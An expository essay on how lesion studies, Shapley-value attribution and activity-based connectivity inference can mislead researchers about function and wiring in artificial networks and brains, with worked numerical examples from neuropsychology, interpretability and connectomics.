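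That conclusion depends on treating the internal analysis as ground truth. To find out what a unit did, Medler and colleagues grouped the inputs that made it similarly active and looked for features those inputs shared. This is close to plotting a tuning curve, which shows what a unit responds to but not whether it contributes to the answer. The carry wire in the adding machine, for example, responded without contributing. Perhaps the unit responded to "not both … and" but the network did not need it for those arguments. If so, both results were correct, since the internal analysis showed what the unit responded to and damaging the network showed what the unit was needed for.

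Networks with nine or 16 hidden units are also likely to contain some very large contribution ratios, so the close match between single units and particular errors may be partly an artefact of the networks' small size. Medler and colleagues infer that a model needs some functional specialisation to produce a double dissociation, but Juola and Plunkett's results with random lesions and Bullinaria's with balanced frequencies suggest that this claim is too strong.

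### Weighing a double dissociation against its rivals

Davies thinks many critics attack an argument that neuropsychologists do not rely on. One counterexample is enough to show that a double dissociation does not prove there are separate modules, and there are now several. But scientists rarely deduce theories from data. They compare the available explanations and prefer the one that best accounts for all the evidence. In 1989, Weiskrantz similarly called the inference a pragmatic argument whose conclusion does not follow with logical certainty.

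Davies expresses the comparison with Bayes' theorem. Let *T*₁ be the theory that one system handles both tasks, *T*₂ the theory that each task has its own system, and *DD* the double dissociation. Then

Pr(*T*₂|*DD*) / Pr(*T*₁|*DD*) = [Pr(*DD*|*T*₂) / Pr(*DD*|*T*₁)] × [Pr(*T*₂) / Pr(*T*₁)]

The last ratio gives the odds in favour of separate systems before the finding, and the ratio to its left is the factor by which the finding should multiply those odds. Suppose other evidence makes a single system four times as probable as separate ones, but the double dissociation is ten times as probable with separate systems as with a single one. The odds then change from 4 to 1 against separate systems to 2.5 to 1 in favour. If the finding were weak enough, or the earlier evidence for a single system strong enough, a single system would remain more probable.

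Damaged networks can help researchers estimate these probabilities. From Plunkett and Bandelow's lesions, Davies puts the probability of the double dissociation under the single-system theory at about 1.3 in a million. This is the chance that two lesions picked at random would form the pair:

2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 0.0000013

Chance is a more plausible explanation than it looks from this figure, because neurologists don't choose two patients at random. They see many people and write about the striking ones. If 1,000 patients varied in the same way as the damaged networks, the chance of finding at least one with the rarer pattern would be about 7 per cent, and the more common pattern would almost certainly turn up as well. The 7 per cent is a rough estimate, because it depends on a single case among the 13,720.

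Researchers would also need the corresponding probability for separate systems. Davies suggests estimating it by training a network with two routes, one only on regular verbs and the other only on irregular verbs, and then damaging the network. Plunkett and Bandelow expected the two kinds of deficit to be more evenly balanced in such a network. If so, researchers could learn more from how often each deficit occurs among many patients than from one striking pair of patients with opposite deficits.

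The location of the damage can help too. Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have damage in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition. Plunkett and Bandelow think that non-overlapping lesions strengthen the case for separate mechanisms, and Davies agrees. If the deficits were chance effects of random damage, there would be no reason for the two deficits to follow damage in different places. But location would not show whether the mechanisms are separate in a case like Plaut's network, where the lesions are in different places but neither place is specific to one kind of word.

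The rival explanations for KT and WB are now quite detailed. Coltheart and his colleagues turned the theory of a word store and a set of rules into a computer model. Other researchers proposed a network with a direct route from letters to sounds and another route through meaning. Unlike the rule module, the direct route can learn irregular words. Plaut and colleagues trained one version of it on 2,998 one-syllable words. It read all of them correctly and read invented words about as well as healthy adults.

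Both theories use more than one component to explain the patients. Bullinaria found that damaging a single-route reading network could reproduce a disorder like KT's but not one like WB's, so there is still good reason to think that reading involves several parts. The double dissociation is much weaker evidence that one part contains rules and another contains words.

### The same inference in language models

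Interpretability researchers face this problem when they disable a set of units in a language model, find that this impairs one ability more than another, and infer that the units are specialised for the first ability. Finding another set with the opposite effect would strengthen the case, but it would not rule out the explanations that apply to smaller networks.

Researchers who study artificial networks have an important advantage over neurologists. As Juola and Plunkett point out, they can damage the same network repeatedly to measure the average effect and how much it varies. Someone who claims that 100 units are specialised for grammar can disable thousands of random sets of 100 units and see how often this causes an equally selective loss. If the researcher chose the 100 units by searching for a large effect, the comparison should include an equally thorough search for units that affect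 an arbitrary category of inputs. The researcher can also vary the number of disabled units to see whether the deficit reverses, as it would if it were a resource artefact.

Even large language models may show artefacts of small scale, because a large network may still rely heavily on a few units for a particular answer. But researchers can measure how much each unit contributes and test abilities on examples that are equally common and equally difficult.

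Differences in the training data are harder to eliminate. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) re-examined a model that stores knowledge about animals and man-made objects. In the original study, cutting connections impaired the naming of both, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more. The original researchers attributed this difference to the kind of damage. When Guest and colleagues trained the same model on a set of examples from earlier work, cutting connections impaired performance on man-made objects more than on animals. They traced the difference to statistical properties of the examples, including how many features the items in each category had.

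## Measuring what each unit contributes

Most of the studies of damaged networks compared an intact network with copies missing one part or a random share of their connections. An investigator with full control of a network can also disable any combination of units. This matters because a unit's importance can depend on which other units are still working.

Suppose either of two units, A and B, can do a network's whole job, much as either side of the mouse's brain could maintain a planned movement. The network scores 100 with one or both units and 0 with neither. An experimenter who removes A, puts it back and then removes B sees no loss either time, so both units look useless even though the network needs at least one of them.

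### Sharing the credit

In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. To apply it to a network, start with every unit disabled and switch the units on one at a time in random order. Credit each unit with the change in score when it comes on. The unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The formula, which *Efficient Shapley values computation for Boolean network models of gene regulation* (2026) applies to networks of genes, is

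*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of units, *S* is any group of units that leaves out unit *i*, |*S*| is the size of that group, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the units in *S* work. The sum runs over all such groups. The fraction is the probability that the units in *S*, and no others, are switched on before unit *i*.

For unit A there are two groups to consider, the empty one and the one that contains only B. Each has a weight of 1/2:

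*φ*(A) = 1/2 × (100 − 0) + 1/2 × (100 − 100) = 50

Unit B also gets 50, and the two values add up to the full score. According to *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), the Shapley value is the only measure that meets four conditions. A unit that never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable units get equal values, the values of all units add up to the total, and a unit's values for two tasks add up to its value for the tasks combined.

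But a Shapley value doesn't show how units work together. If the network needed both A and B, each single lesion would lower performance by 100 points, and the Shapley values would again be 50 each. To tell the two networks apart, an investigator can take the pair's contribution and subtract what each unit contributes while the other is disabled. In the network where either unit is enough, this gives 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, which indicates redundancy. In the network that needs both, it gives 100 − 0 − 0 = 100, which indicates that the units depend on each other.

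### Foraging agents with evolved networks

Eytan Ruppin's group at Tel Aviv University worked on this problem with simulated animals. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes a typical experiment, in which an agent lives for 150 steps on a 30-by-30 grid. The grid contains 250 items of poison and, in one corner, 30 items of food. A network of 15 to 50 neurons, including five sensors and four motor neurons, controls the agent. The network's connection strengths evolve over 10,000 to 30,000 generations rather than being set by a designer. Agents that eat more food and less poison are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherit their connection strengths with random changes.

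Single lesions revealed a "command neuron" that switches an agent from searching for the food zone to foraging in it once the agent has eaten. They did worse on a ten-neuron network that Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built by hand in *Who Does What?* to mislead the usual methods. Neuron 9 was active but had no effect on performance, yet correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave it a high score. Neurons 4 to 6 were partly redundant, so single lesions missed their importance.

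Aharonov-Barki and colleagues proposed a method that uses lesions of several neurons at once. It gives each neuron a contribution *c* and looks for the contributions, and the rising curve *f*, that best fit

performance = *f*(sum of *c* over the intact neurons)

The curve lets the method handle simple redundancy. If A and B each contribute 0.5, and *f* equals 100 for any total of 0.5 or more, performance stays at 100 when one unit is lost but falls to 0 when both are. After fitting 64 of the network's 1,024 possible lesion patterns, the method identified the important neurons and predicted performance on a test set of 230 patterns, with a correlation of 0.998 between predicted and actual scores.

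On three evolved controllers, the correlations were all above 0.99. The method gave motor neurons almost no credit in an agent with a position sensor, but substantial credit in two agents that used feedback from their motors as a form of memory. This agreed with the group's earlier analysis of the same networks, but that analysis used conventional tools, so it is weaker ground truth than a hand-built design. The predictions are a better check because anyone can test them by damaging the network and measuring its performance. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues developed the method further and found that it predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions did.

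The method did not work for every network. Ruppin reported that more complex controllers could not be described accurately by assigning contributions only to individual neurons. For example, suppose A and B together can do a job, and so can C and D, but no other pair can. A and B must then contribute more in total than A and C, so B must contribute more than C. But C and D must also contribute more in total than B and D, so C must contribute more than B, which is a contradiction.

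None of these four units is necessary or sufficient by itself. *Lost in translation* calls such a factor an "INUS condition", the philosophers' term for an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Each unit has a Shapley value of 25, which is a fair share of the credit but doesn't show which units form a pair.

In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values. They tested this method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, on a model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of real ones. In its basic form, the method needs the score for every combination of lesions. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin scored every combination in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking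 and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, using ten-neuron controllers for agents that had to stand still for an exact number of steps before eating. Credit was spread more evenly across the neurons when the agents had to wait longer.

A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ combinations of neurons, too many to test. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations and applies this method to foraging controllers with up to 100 elements.

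The results also depend on what counts as a lesion, as they did on the 6502. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues made a neuron fire at random but kept its average rate the same. This destroys the information in the neuron's signal without changing the average input to other neurons. Silencing the neuron would also change that average input.

### A neuron that the network can do without

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single lesions with Shapley values in a network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network, which has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed version of two game frames, and six output neurons represent the possible actions. The network learned the game only modestly well, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player.

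Fakhar and Hilgetag first silenced each neuron and cut each connection in turn, and ran 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. Silencing neuron 0, the output for "no action", made little difference. But one of its 11 connections runs from the neuron back to itself, and cutting this loop did more damage than silencing the whole neuron or cutting any other connection.

The wiring explains this. Input neuron −4 excites neuron 0, and the loop inhibits neuron 0. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes so active that it beats the other outputs, and the agent mostly does nothing. If the excitation is missing too, neuron 0 stays quiet and the agent plays normally.

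| Excitation from neuron −4 | Self-inhibiting loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays normally |
| Cut | Intact | Plays normally |
| Intact | Cut | Mostly does nothing |
| Cut | Cut | Plays normally |

Cutting the excitatory connection alone has no effect, so a single-lesion study would call it irrelevant. Now suppose that normal play scores 100 and doing nothing scores 0, and consider only these two connections:

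*φ*(excitation) = 1/2 × (0 − 100) + 1/2 × (100 − 100) = −50

*φ*(loop) = 1/2 × (100 − 100) + 1/2 × (100 − 0) = 50

The excitation gets a negative value because it does harm whenever the loop is missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs when they estimated Shapley values for the whole network from 1,000 random orders, which involved about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

Real brains can behave similarly. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex impairs vision and subsequent damage to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, partly restores it. A researcher who knew only about the first injury could easily overestimate how much vision depends on the damaged cortex.

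Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the Shapley ranking as the more accurate one. They have a good case for the connections, where the wiring confirms the ranking, but their argument is less convincing for whole neurons. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, although the network plays about as well without it. They attribute its high value to the loop. But silencing neuron 0 removes both the loop and the excitation that the loop counteracts, so the loop's importance doesn't explain why the whole neuron should matter.

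In a network of 19 neurons, an ordinary single lesion accounts for only about 5 per cent of the Shapley calculation, because the group that contains all the other neurons has a weight of 1/19. The rest comes from networks that have already lost between one and 18 other neurons, or 9.5 on average. The single lesion is therefore the better test of whether the intact network needs neuron 0, while the Shapley value is more useful for finding units that matter only when others fail.

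### Quiet units with large effects

Researchers who can't perturb a system often judge a unit's role from its activity. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*. They computed Shapley values at every moment, dividing up the output signal rather than a score.

The first test used an artificial neuron that receives 30 sine waves. When the neuron only adds its inputs, each wave's contribution is identical to the wave. When the neuron doubles the total, each contribution doubles too. But most artificial neurons also pass the total through a curve such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Each contribution then depends on the other inputs.

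Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Suppose one input is 2 and the other is 1. The output is tanh(3), or 0.995, and the Shapley value of the first input is

1/2 × tanh(2) + 1/2 × [tanh(3) − tanh(1)] ≈ 0.60

If the other input changes to −2, the first input's value rises to 0.96, although its activity is still 2. An experimenter who recorded only the first input's activity would see no change.

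Fakhar and colleagues then used an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the readout, the weights that combine the units' activity into an output. The network had 36 units and learned to continue a chaotic signal. Some units' contributions followed their activity, some moved in the opposite direction, and some were unrelated to it. Unit 32's activity varied only between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it contributed a lot to the output.

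This is partly because the output is a weighted sum, so a faint signal can have a large effect if its readout weight is large. Units with larger weights did tend to have contributions that varied more. An investigator who knew the weights could allow for this by multiplying each unit's activity by its weight. These products also add up to the output, but they differ from the Shapley values because disabling a unit changes the activity of the units it feeds into. A unit's Shapley value includes these indirect effects.

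Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after each lesion to keep the damaged network stable, so the remaining units could partly make up for the missing ones. A unit's measured contribution therefore reflects how hard it is to replace as well as what it did in the intact network. Fakhar and colleagues report that the retraining did not change the overall pattern, and the single-neuron examples involve no retraining.

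### Selective units in image classifiers

A tuning curve can mislead in the same way. Neuroscientists often assume that a cell that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus is important for processing it. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption in networks that classify images. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(*μ*max − *μ*other) / (*μ*max + *μ*other)

where *μ*max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class of image and *μ*other is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. When Morcos and colleagues disabled units, selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost.

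Lindsay cites this study and several later ones as evidence that single-cell selectivity matters much less than neuroscientists have supposed, and may even be associated with worse performance. In one of the later studies, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos changed the training to encourage or discourage selectivity. Discouraging it did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy, while encouraging it made the networks perform worse. This experiment provides stronger evidence than ablation alone because it changes selectivity directly.

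However, overall accuracy can hide a unit's effect on a single class. In a network that distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, losing a unit that is essential for recognising one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the effect on particular classes well, so a "cat unit" may matter a good deal for recognising cats.

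Disabling one unit at a time also misses redundancy. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou estimated Shapley values for the filters of a large image classifier, where a filter is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Removing a few of the filters with the highest values destroyed the network's accuracy.

### Lesion maps of the human brain

Researchers who study human patients can't choose which combinations of regions to damage, so they usually compare stroke patients whose injuries differ. The standard method divides the brain image into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, it tests whether patients with damage there score worse on a test of a given ability than patients without it. The voxels with the strongest effects form a map of the regions that the ability seems to depend on.

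Yee-Haur Mah and colleagues tested this method in 2014 using images of real stroke damage and simulated deficits. They chose a region as the ground truth and assigned a deficit to the patients whose lesions affected it. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance between the region on the resulting map and the one they had chosen. The method put regions in the wrong place, and the errors were systematic.

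The errors arise because strokes follow blood vessels. A blocked artery damages much of the tissue it supplies, so some voxels are nearly always damaged together. Suppose an ability depends on a region with two halves, and damage to either half causes a deficit. Of 100 patients, 20 have damage to the left half and another 20 to the right half. The same artery also supplies a neighbouring area that has nothing to do with the ability, so all 40 have damage there too.

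| Damaged area | Patients with damage who have the deficit | Patients without damage who have the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| Right half | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| Irrelevant neighbour | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |

The irrelevant neighbour predicts the deficit perfectly, so it has the strongest result on the map. Data from another 1,000 patients with the same pattern of strokes would only make researchers more confident in the mistake, and a study at a second hospital would probably replicate it.

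Christoph Sperber and Hans-Otto Karnath later argued that the simulations had made the standard method look worse than it is in practice. Researchers often correct for the total size of each lesion and leave out voxels that are damaged in very few patients. In Sperber and Karnath's own simulations, these two steps together markedly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

Another response is to analyse the whole pattern of damage at once instead of testing each voxel separately. Zavaglia and colleagues did this with Shapley values for 148 stroke patients. They divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations of damaged and intact regions per side. But they had lesion data from only 77 patients for the left side and 72 for the right, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict the scores for every combination.

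Different versions of Zavaglia and colleagues' analysis gave almost identical results. This shows that the results are stable, but not that they are correct, since nobody knows the true contributions of these regions. Many of the scores used to calculate the Shapley values are predictions about injuries that no patient in the study had. The researchers found that a linear model worked best for these predictions, but a linear model largely adds up the regions' separate effects, so it can capture little of the interactions that make Shapley values useful.

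Mah and colleagues had expected that methods using the whole pattern of damage would find the true location. But when Sperber, Daniel Wiesen and Karnath tested one such method on simulated deficits, it misplaced regions along the blood vessels about as much as the standard method did. In the example with 100 patients, no analysis of the images and deficits alone could identify the correct region, because damage to the neighbour always comes with damage to one of the two halves. Researchers would need some patients with a different pattern of damage, such as people who had surgery that removed the neighbour but left both halves intact.

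## Inferring wiring from activity in simulated circuits

Inferring a circuit's wiring from recordings of its activity can mislead neuroscientists, because neurons with a shared input tend to fire together whether or not they are connected. Lesion maps of the brain can mislead in a similar way, because one blocked artery damages several neighbouring areas together.

Tracing connections through a microscope is slow and expensive, so neuroscientists have tried for decades to infer them from recordings of many neurons' activity over time. They estimate which neurons connect and, ideally, the direction and strength of each connection. In a simulation, the investigator sets the connections and can check the estimates against them.

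### Common inputs and common targets

The simplest test circuit is a linear network, in which each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the other units' activity plus some random noise:

*x* = *Wx* + noise

Here *x* is the list of activities, and the entry *W*ᵢⱼ in the table *W* is the strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*. Suppose the noise in each unit is independent and has a variance of 1. The covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together, are then

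covariance = (*I* − *W*)⁻¹(*I* − *W*)⁻ᵀ

where *I* is the identity matrix and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The investigator can measure the left side and wants to know *W*.

If unit A drives units B and C with a weight of 0.5 each, and there are no other connections, then B and C each have a variance of 0.5² + 1 = 1.25, and their covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their correlation is therefore 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, although neither affects the other. Inferring a connection between B and C from this correlation is called a common-input error.

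Partial correlation removes it. This measure describes how two units vary together after allowing for all the other recorded units, and it comes from the inverse of the covariance table:

*P* = (*I* − *W*)ᵀ(*I* − *W*)

The partial correlation of two units is their entry in *P* with its sign reversed, divided by the square root of the product of their diagonal entries. The entry for B and C is 0, so their partial correlation is also 0, which is correct.

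Now suppose A and B both drive C with a weight of 0.5 but are not connected to each other. Their ordinary correlation is correctly 0. But their partial correlation is −0.25/1.25 = −0.2, because their shared entry in *P* is 0.25 and their diagonal entries are both 1.25. This common-target error arises from controlling for C. If C is very active while A is quiet, B has probably been active, so knowing C makes A informative about B.

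Multiplying out *P* shows where both results come from. For two different units *i* and *j*,

*P*ᵢⱼ = −*W*ᵢⱼ − *W*ⱼᵢ + Σₖ *W*ₖᵢ*W*ₖⱼ

The first two terms are the direct connections, and the sum covers every unit *k* that both units drive. If all the connections are excitatory, the sum cannot be negative, so a positive partial correlation means that at least one unit drives the other. This does not hold if some connections are inhibitory. If A excites C with a weight of 0.5 and B inhibits C with a weight of −0.5, the partial correlation of A and B is +0.2, even though neither drives the other. A real connection can also go undetected. If A drives B with a weight of 0.25 and both drive C with a weight of 0.5, the terms cancel and the partial correlation is 0.

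Partial correlation is unchanged when *i* and *j* are swapped, so it can't show which unit drives the other. A network of a thousand units also has 999,000 possible directed connections but only 500,500 distinct variances and covariances. Many different wirings therefore produce exactly the same covariances, and measuring the covariances more precisely can't distinguish them. Identifying the wiring requires additional information, such as the timing of the activity, or an additional assumption, such as that most connections are absent.

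### Neurons that nobody recorded

Partial correlation can allow for a common input only if the experimenter recorded it. If the experimenter records B and C but not A, the partial correlation is 0.2 again. A hidden unit in the middle of a chain causes a milder error. If A drives a hidden unit with a weight of 0.5, and the hidden unit drives B with the same weight, A appears to drive B directly with a weight of 0.25. This weight correctly describes A's influence on B, but there is no direct connection between them.

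Charitat, Geffray and Pouzat (2026), in *Simulation Based Inference of a Simple Neural Network Structure*, point out that even a recording of many neurons covers only a tiny fraction of a brain's network. They therefore use simple statistics, such as how often neurons fire and how long they wait between spikes, to estimate only how likely any two neurons are to be connected. On a toy model, this worked significantly better than reconstructing the recorded part of the network and counting its connections. The method would suit comparing how densely two circuits are wired, but it can't show which neurons are connected.

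### Strong feedback misleads even with complete recordings

Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete (2020) showed that recording every neuron doesn't solve the problem of inferring wiring from activity. They simulated a ring of neurons, according to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits…* (2020). Every neuron's connections had the same "Mexican hat" profile, in which the weight depends on distance around the ring, with a central peak and a dip on either side. A single number, *r*, multiplied every weight, so Das and Fiete could strengthen the feedback without changing which neurons were connected.

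The ring behaved like a sensory circuit with weak feedback, amplified its input with medium feedback, and behaved like a memory circuit with strong feedback, forming its own patterns of activity. Das and Fiete applied a wide range of inference methods to these networks. When the feedback was strong, the methods inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. Even sophisticated methods made this error with unlimited data from every cell.

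A ring of four linear units shows why strong feedback makes wiring harder to infer from activity. Each unit excites its two neighbours and has no connection to the unit opposite.

| Weight of each connection | Correlation between neighbours | Correlation between opposite units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

When the connections are weak, connected pairs have clearly higher correlations than the others. When they are strong, activity spreads around the ring and every pair becomes highly correlated, so an investigator has to distinguish a correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.85 to find the connected pairs. Partial correlation can still identify them here because it assumes linearity and the four units are exactly linear.

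Real neurons never match a method's assumptions as closely as simulated ones can. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes false connections in the inferred wiring to a mismatch between the process that generated the data and the statistical model used for inference. Because the model can't fully account for a correlation through the true pathway, fitting it produces a false connection that accounts for the rest.

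For example, suppose A drives B and C again, but they respond to the square of A's activity, so positive and negative values of the same size excite them equally. If A's activity follows a bell curve centred on zero, A has no linear correlation with B or C, so partial correlation doesn't remove the correlation that A causes between them. The partial correlation between B and C is only about 0.02 with a weight of 0.1, but 0.67 with a weight of 1. Recording for longer would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

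Das and Fiete also proposed a remedy, described in Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020). An experimenter can apply a simple input that suppresses the network, then measure activity while the network is far from its usual state. This presumably helps because the neurons have not yet settled into a shared pattern, so direct influences are easier to see. Das and Fiete suggest that with enough such data, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods give on ordinary activity. The remedy requires disturbing the circuit, so it doesn't help with existing recordings.

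Other simulations support the claim that strong coupling is a problem. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) describes a network in which some neurons strongly drove the rest. The neurons often fired in synchrony, and the estimated connections did not match the true ones, even for the weak connections. The paper attributes this to a lack of variety in the activity, since the separate effects of neurons that always fire together cannot be distinguished.

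Too little coordination between neurons can also make connections harder to infer. In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated cultures of 512 neurons in 64 small modules, varying the strength of excitation and the level of background noise. They inferred connections with generalised transfer entropy, which, like Granger causality, tests whether one neuron's past activity helps predict another's future activity, but doesn't assume a linear relationship. Reconstruction was generally best between the extremes of network-wide synchrony and activity dominated by noise, though this was less true of highly modular networks.

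The same wiring can therefore look different when the activity changes. If a method finds fewer connections in patients with a disorder than in healthy people, the patients may have different wiring or the same wiring with different activity.

### The connectomics challenge

In 2014 the organisers of the First Neural Connectomics Challenge invited researchers to recover the wiring of simulated networks from their activity. The data imitated calcium imaging, in which neurons contain a marker that glows when they fire. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (2017) describes how the organisers simulated spiking neurons, converted the spikes into a fluorescence signal and sampled it every 20 milliseconds for an hour. Each of the main networks had 1,000 neurons and about 15,000 connections, or 1.5 per cent of all possible connections.

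The winning team, Sutera, Joly and colleagues, based its method on partial correlation. In *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (2014), they explain that most of the improvement came from cleaning the signals first. They smoothed each neuron's signal over a few frames, subtracted the previous frame so that only sudden rises remained, and discarded rises below a threshold. They also gave less weight to moments when much of the network was active, because the imaging is too slow to show which neuron triggered which when many fire within a frame or two.

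The table gives results for one of the networks. The ranking score is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above an unconnected pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The precision score is similar to the average precision measure that Wang and Kording used for the chip, and guessing scores about 0.015 on it.

| Method | Ranking score | Precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, raw signals | 0.78 | 0.07 |
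| Ordinary correlation, cleaned signals | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Generalised transfer entropy | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Partial correlation, cleaned signals | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Winning method, tuned for the contest | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Ordinary correlation on cleaned signals did better than partial correlation on raw ones, so a theoretically correct method can do worse than a cruder one if the measurements don't suit it.

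The organisers judged entries only by the ranking score, which makes the results look better than they are. As on the chip, true connections are rare. A method that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unconnected pairs would produce about 49,000 false connections, more than three times the number of true ones.

Partial correlation doesn't show the direction of a connection, but this accounts for only part of the low precision. Sutera and colleagues calculated that a method that identified the connected pairs perfectly, but not their directions, would have a precision score of 0.79 on one of the networks.

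They also doubted their best result. They had tuned the winning version on one of the challenge networks and checked their choices against the scores of 145 entries. They thought this version "clearly overfits the simulator" and that the simpler version should do equally well on new data. So researchers can end up adapting a method to the test system even when the ground truth is known.

### Simulated brain scans

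Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in regions that contain huge numbers of neurons. Stephen Smith and colleagues (2011) at Oxford simulated fMRI recordings from a wide range of known networks, in 28 simulations of 50 subjects each, and used them to compare many methods of finding the connections. Their summary and data are on FMRIB's *NetSim* page.

On good data, several methods were very sensitive to true connections. These included partial correlation and a regularised version of it, which favours networks with few connections. They also included several Bayes net methods, which search for a single network that explains all the regions together. Methods that used more complicated statistics of the signals were less sensitive.

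Methods that relied on time lags did very poorly. According to *Functional Neuroimaging in Traumatic Brain Injury*, these included Granger causality, which had given mixed results on the chip. One reason is that blood responds slowly to neural activity, and at different speeds in different places. Suppose region A influences region B within 50 milliseconds, but the blood response peaks after 6 seconds in A and after 5.5 seconds in B. The signal from B then peaks first, and a method that relies on order could wrongly conclude that B influences A.

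Direction was hard to infer with the other methods too. Patel's tau was the most promising, and Smith and colleagues found it reasonably successful. It relies on an asymmetry in when two regions are active, rather than on time lags. If B is usually active when A is, but A is often inactive when B is active, the pattern suggests which region influences the other.

A later method handles lags in the blood response better. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* reports simulations with offsets of 0.4 to 0.8 seconds between connected regions, in which the method detected the true direction 72 to 77 per cent of the time. Larger offsets made it miss more connections but not reverse more of them, and for many purposes a missed connection is a less serious error than a reversed one.

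The most damaging problem in the Oxford simulations was drawing the regions in the wrong places, rather than the choice of statistics. Misplaced regions mixed activity from different parts of the network into each signal, which made the estimates extremely unreliable. Smith and colleagues warned researchers to be very cautious about results based on regions from anatomical atlases.

### A crab circuit with known synapses

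A method that works on simulated neurons may not work on real ones, which are more complex. A few real circuits are small enough that physiologists have established their connections directly. One is in the crab *Cancer borealis*, in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements. Three units in this circuit, called PD, LP and PY, fire bursts one after another in a repeating rhythm. Five of the six possible connections between them exist, all of them inhibitory, and only the one from PY to PD is missing.

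Kispersky and colleagues had applied linear Granger causality to recordings from this circuit and got the wrong wiring. It found three strong links, from PD to LP, LP to PY and PY to PD, which only reflect the order in which the neurons fire. In *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity Alone*, Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013) replaced the model of smoothly varying firing rates with a nonlinear model that predicts the probability of a spike at each moment from earlier spikes. They also measured each connection by how much it changes that probability, rather than by how much including it improves the prediction, as Granger causality does.

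| | Measured by improvement in prediction | Measured by size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear firing-rate model | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nonlinear spike model | Wrong | Correct, with a suitable threshold |

Statistical significance did not help identify the wiring, because all six possible connections were highly significant in the spike model. Effect sizes were more informative. PY to PD was the weakest connection in recordings from four animals. Estimates stabilized after about 30 seconds of data.

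Several features of the circuit made this possible. Physiologists can record each unit from a separate nerve, so they know which neuron produced each spike. The three recorded units are enough to generate the rhythm, which makes an important hidden input unlikely. The spike model also suited the data. In Gerhard and colleagues' simulations, the fitted model kept up the rhythm for at least 500 seconds in nine of ten runs, while activity in the linear model began to diverge after two seconds.

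The result is less decisive than it sounds, because Gerhard and colleagues had to choose a threshold, which requires some idea of how many connections exist. There was also only one false connection to avoid, since only one is missing. The order of firing may also have influenced the estimates. The three possible connections that run in the order of firing, including the missing one from PY to PD, all seemed weaker than the three that run against it. Gerhard and colleagues attributed the strong estimates to the target neurons' silence during the relevant period. If the order of firing alone determined which three estimates were weak, a random guess among those three would have a one-in-three chance of finding the missing connection.

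Experiments with drugs provide better evidence. Picrotoxin blocks many of the circuit's inhibitory synapses, and after researchers applied it, the estimated strengths of the five real connections fell by 85 per cent on average. The estimate for PY to PD stayed close to zero. If the method merely reflected the order of firing, there would be no obvious reason to expect these results.

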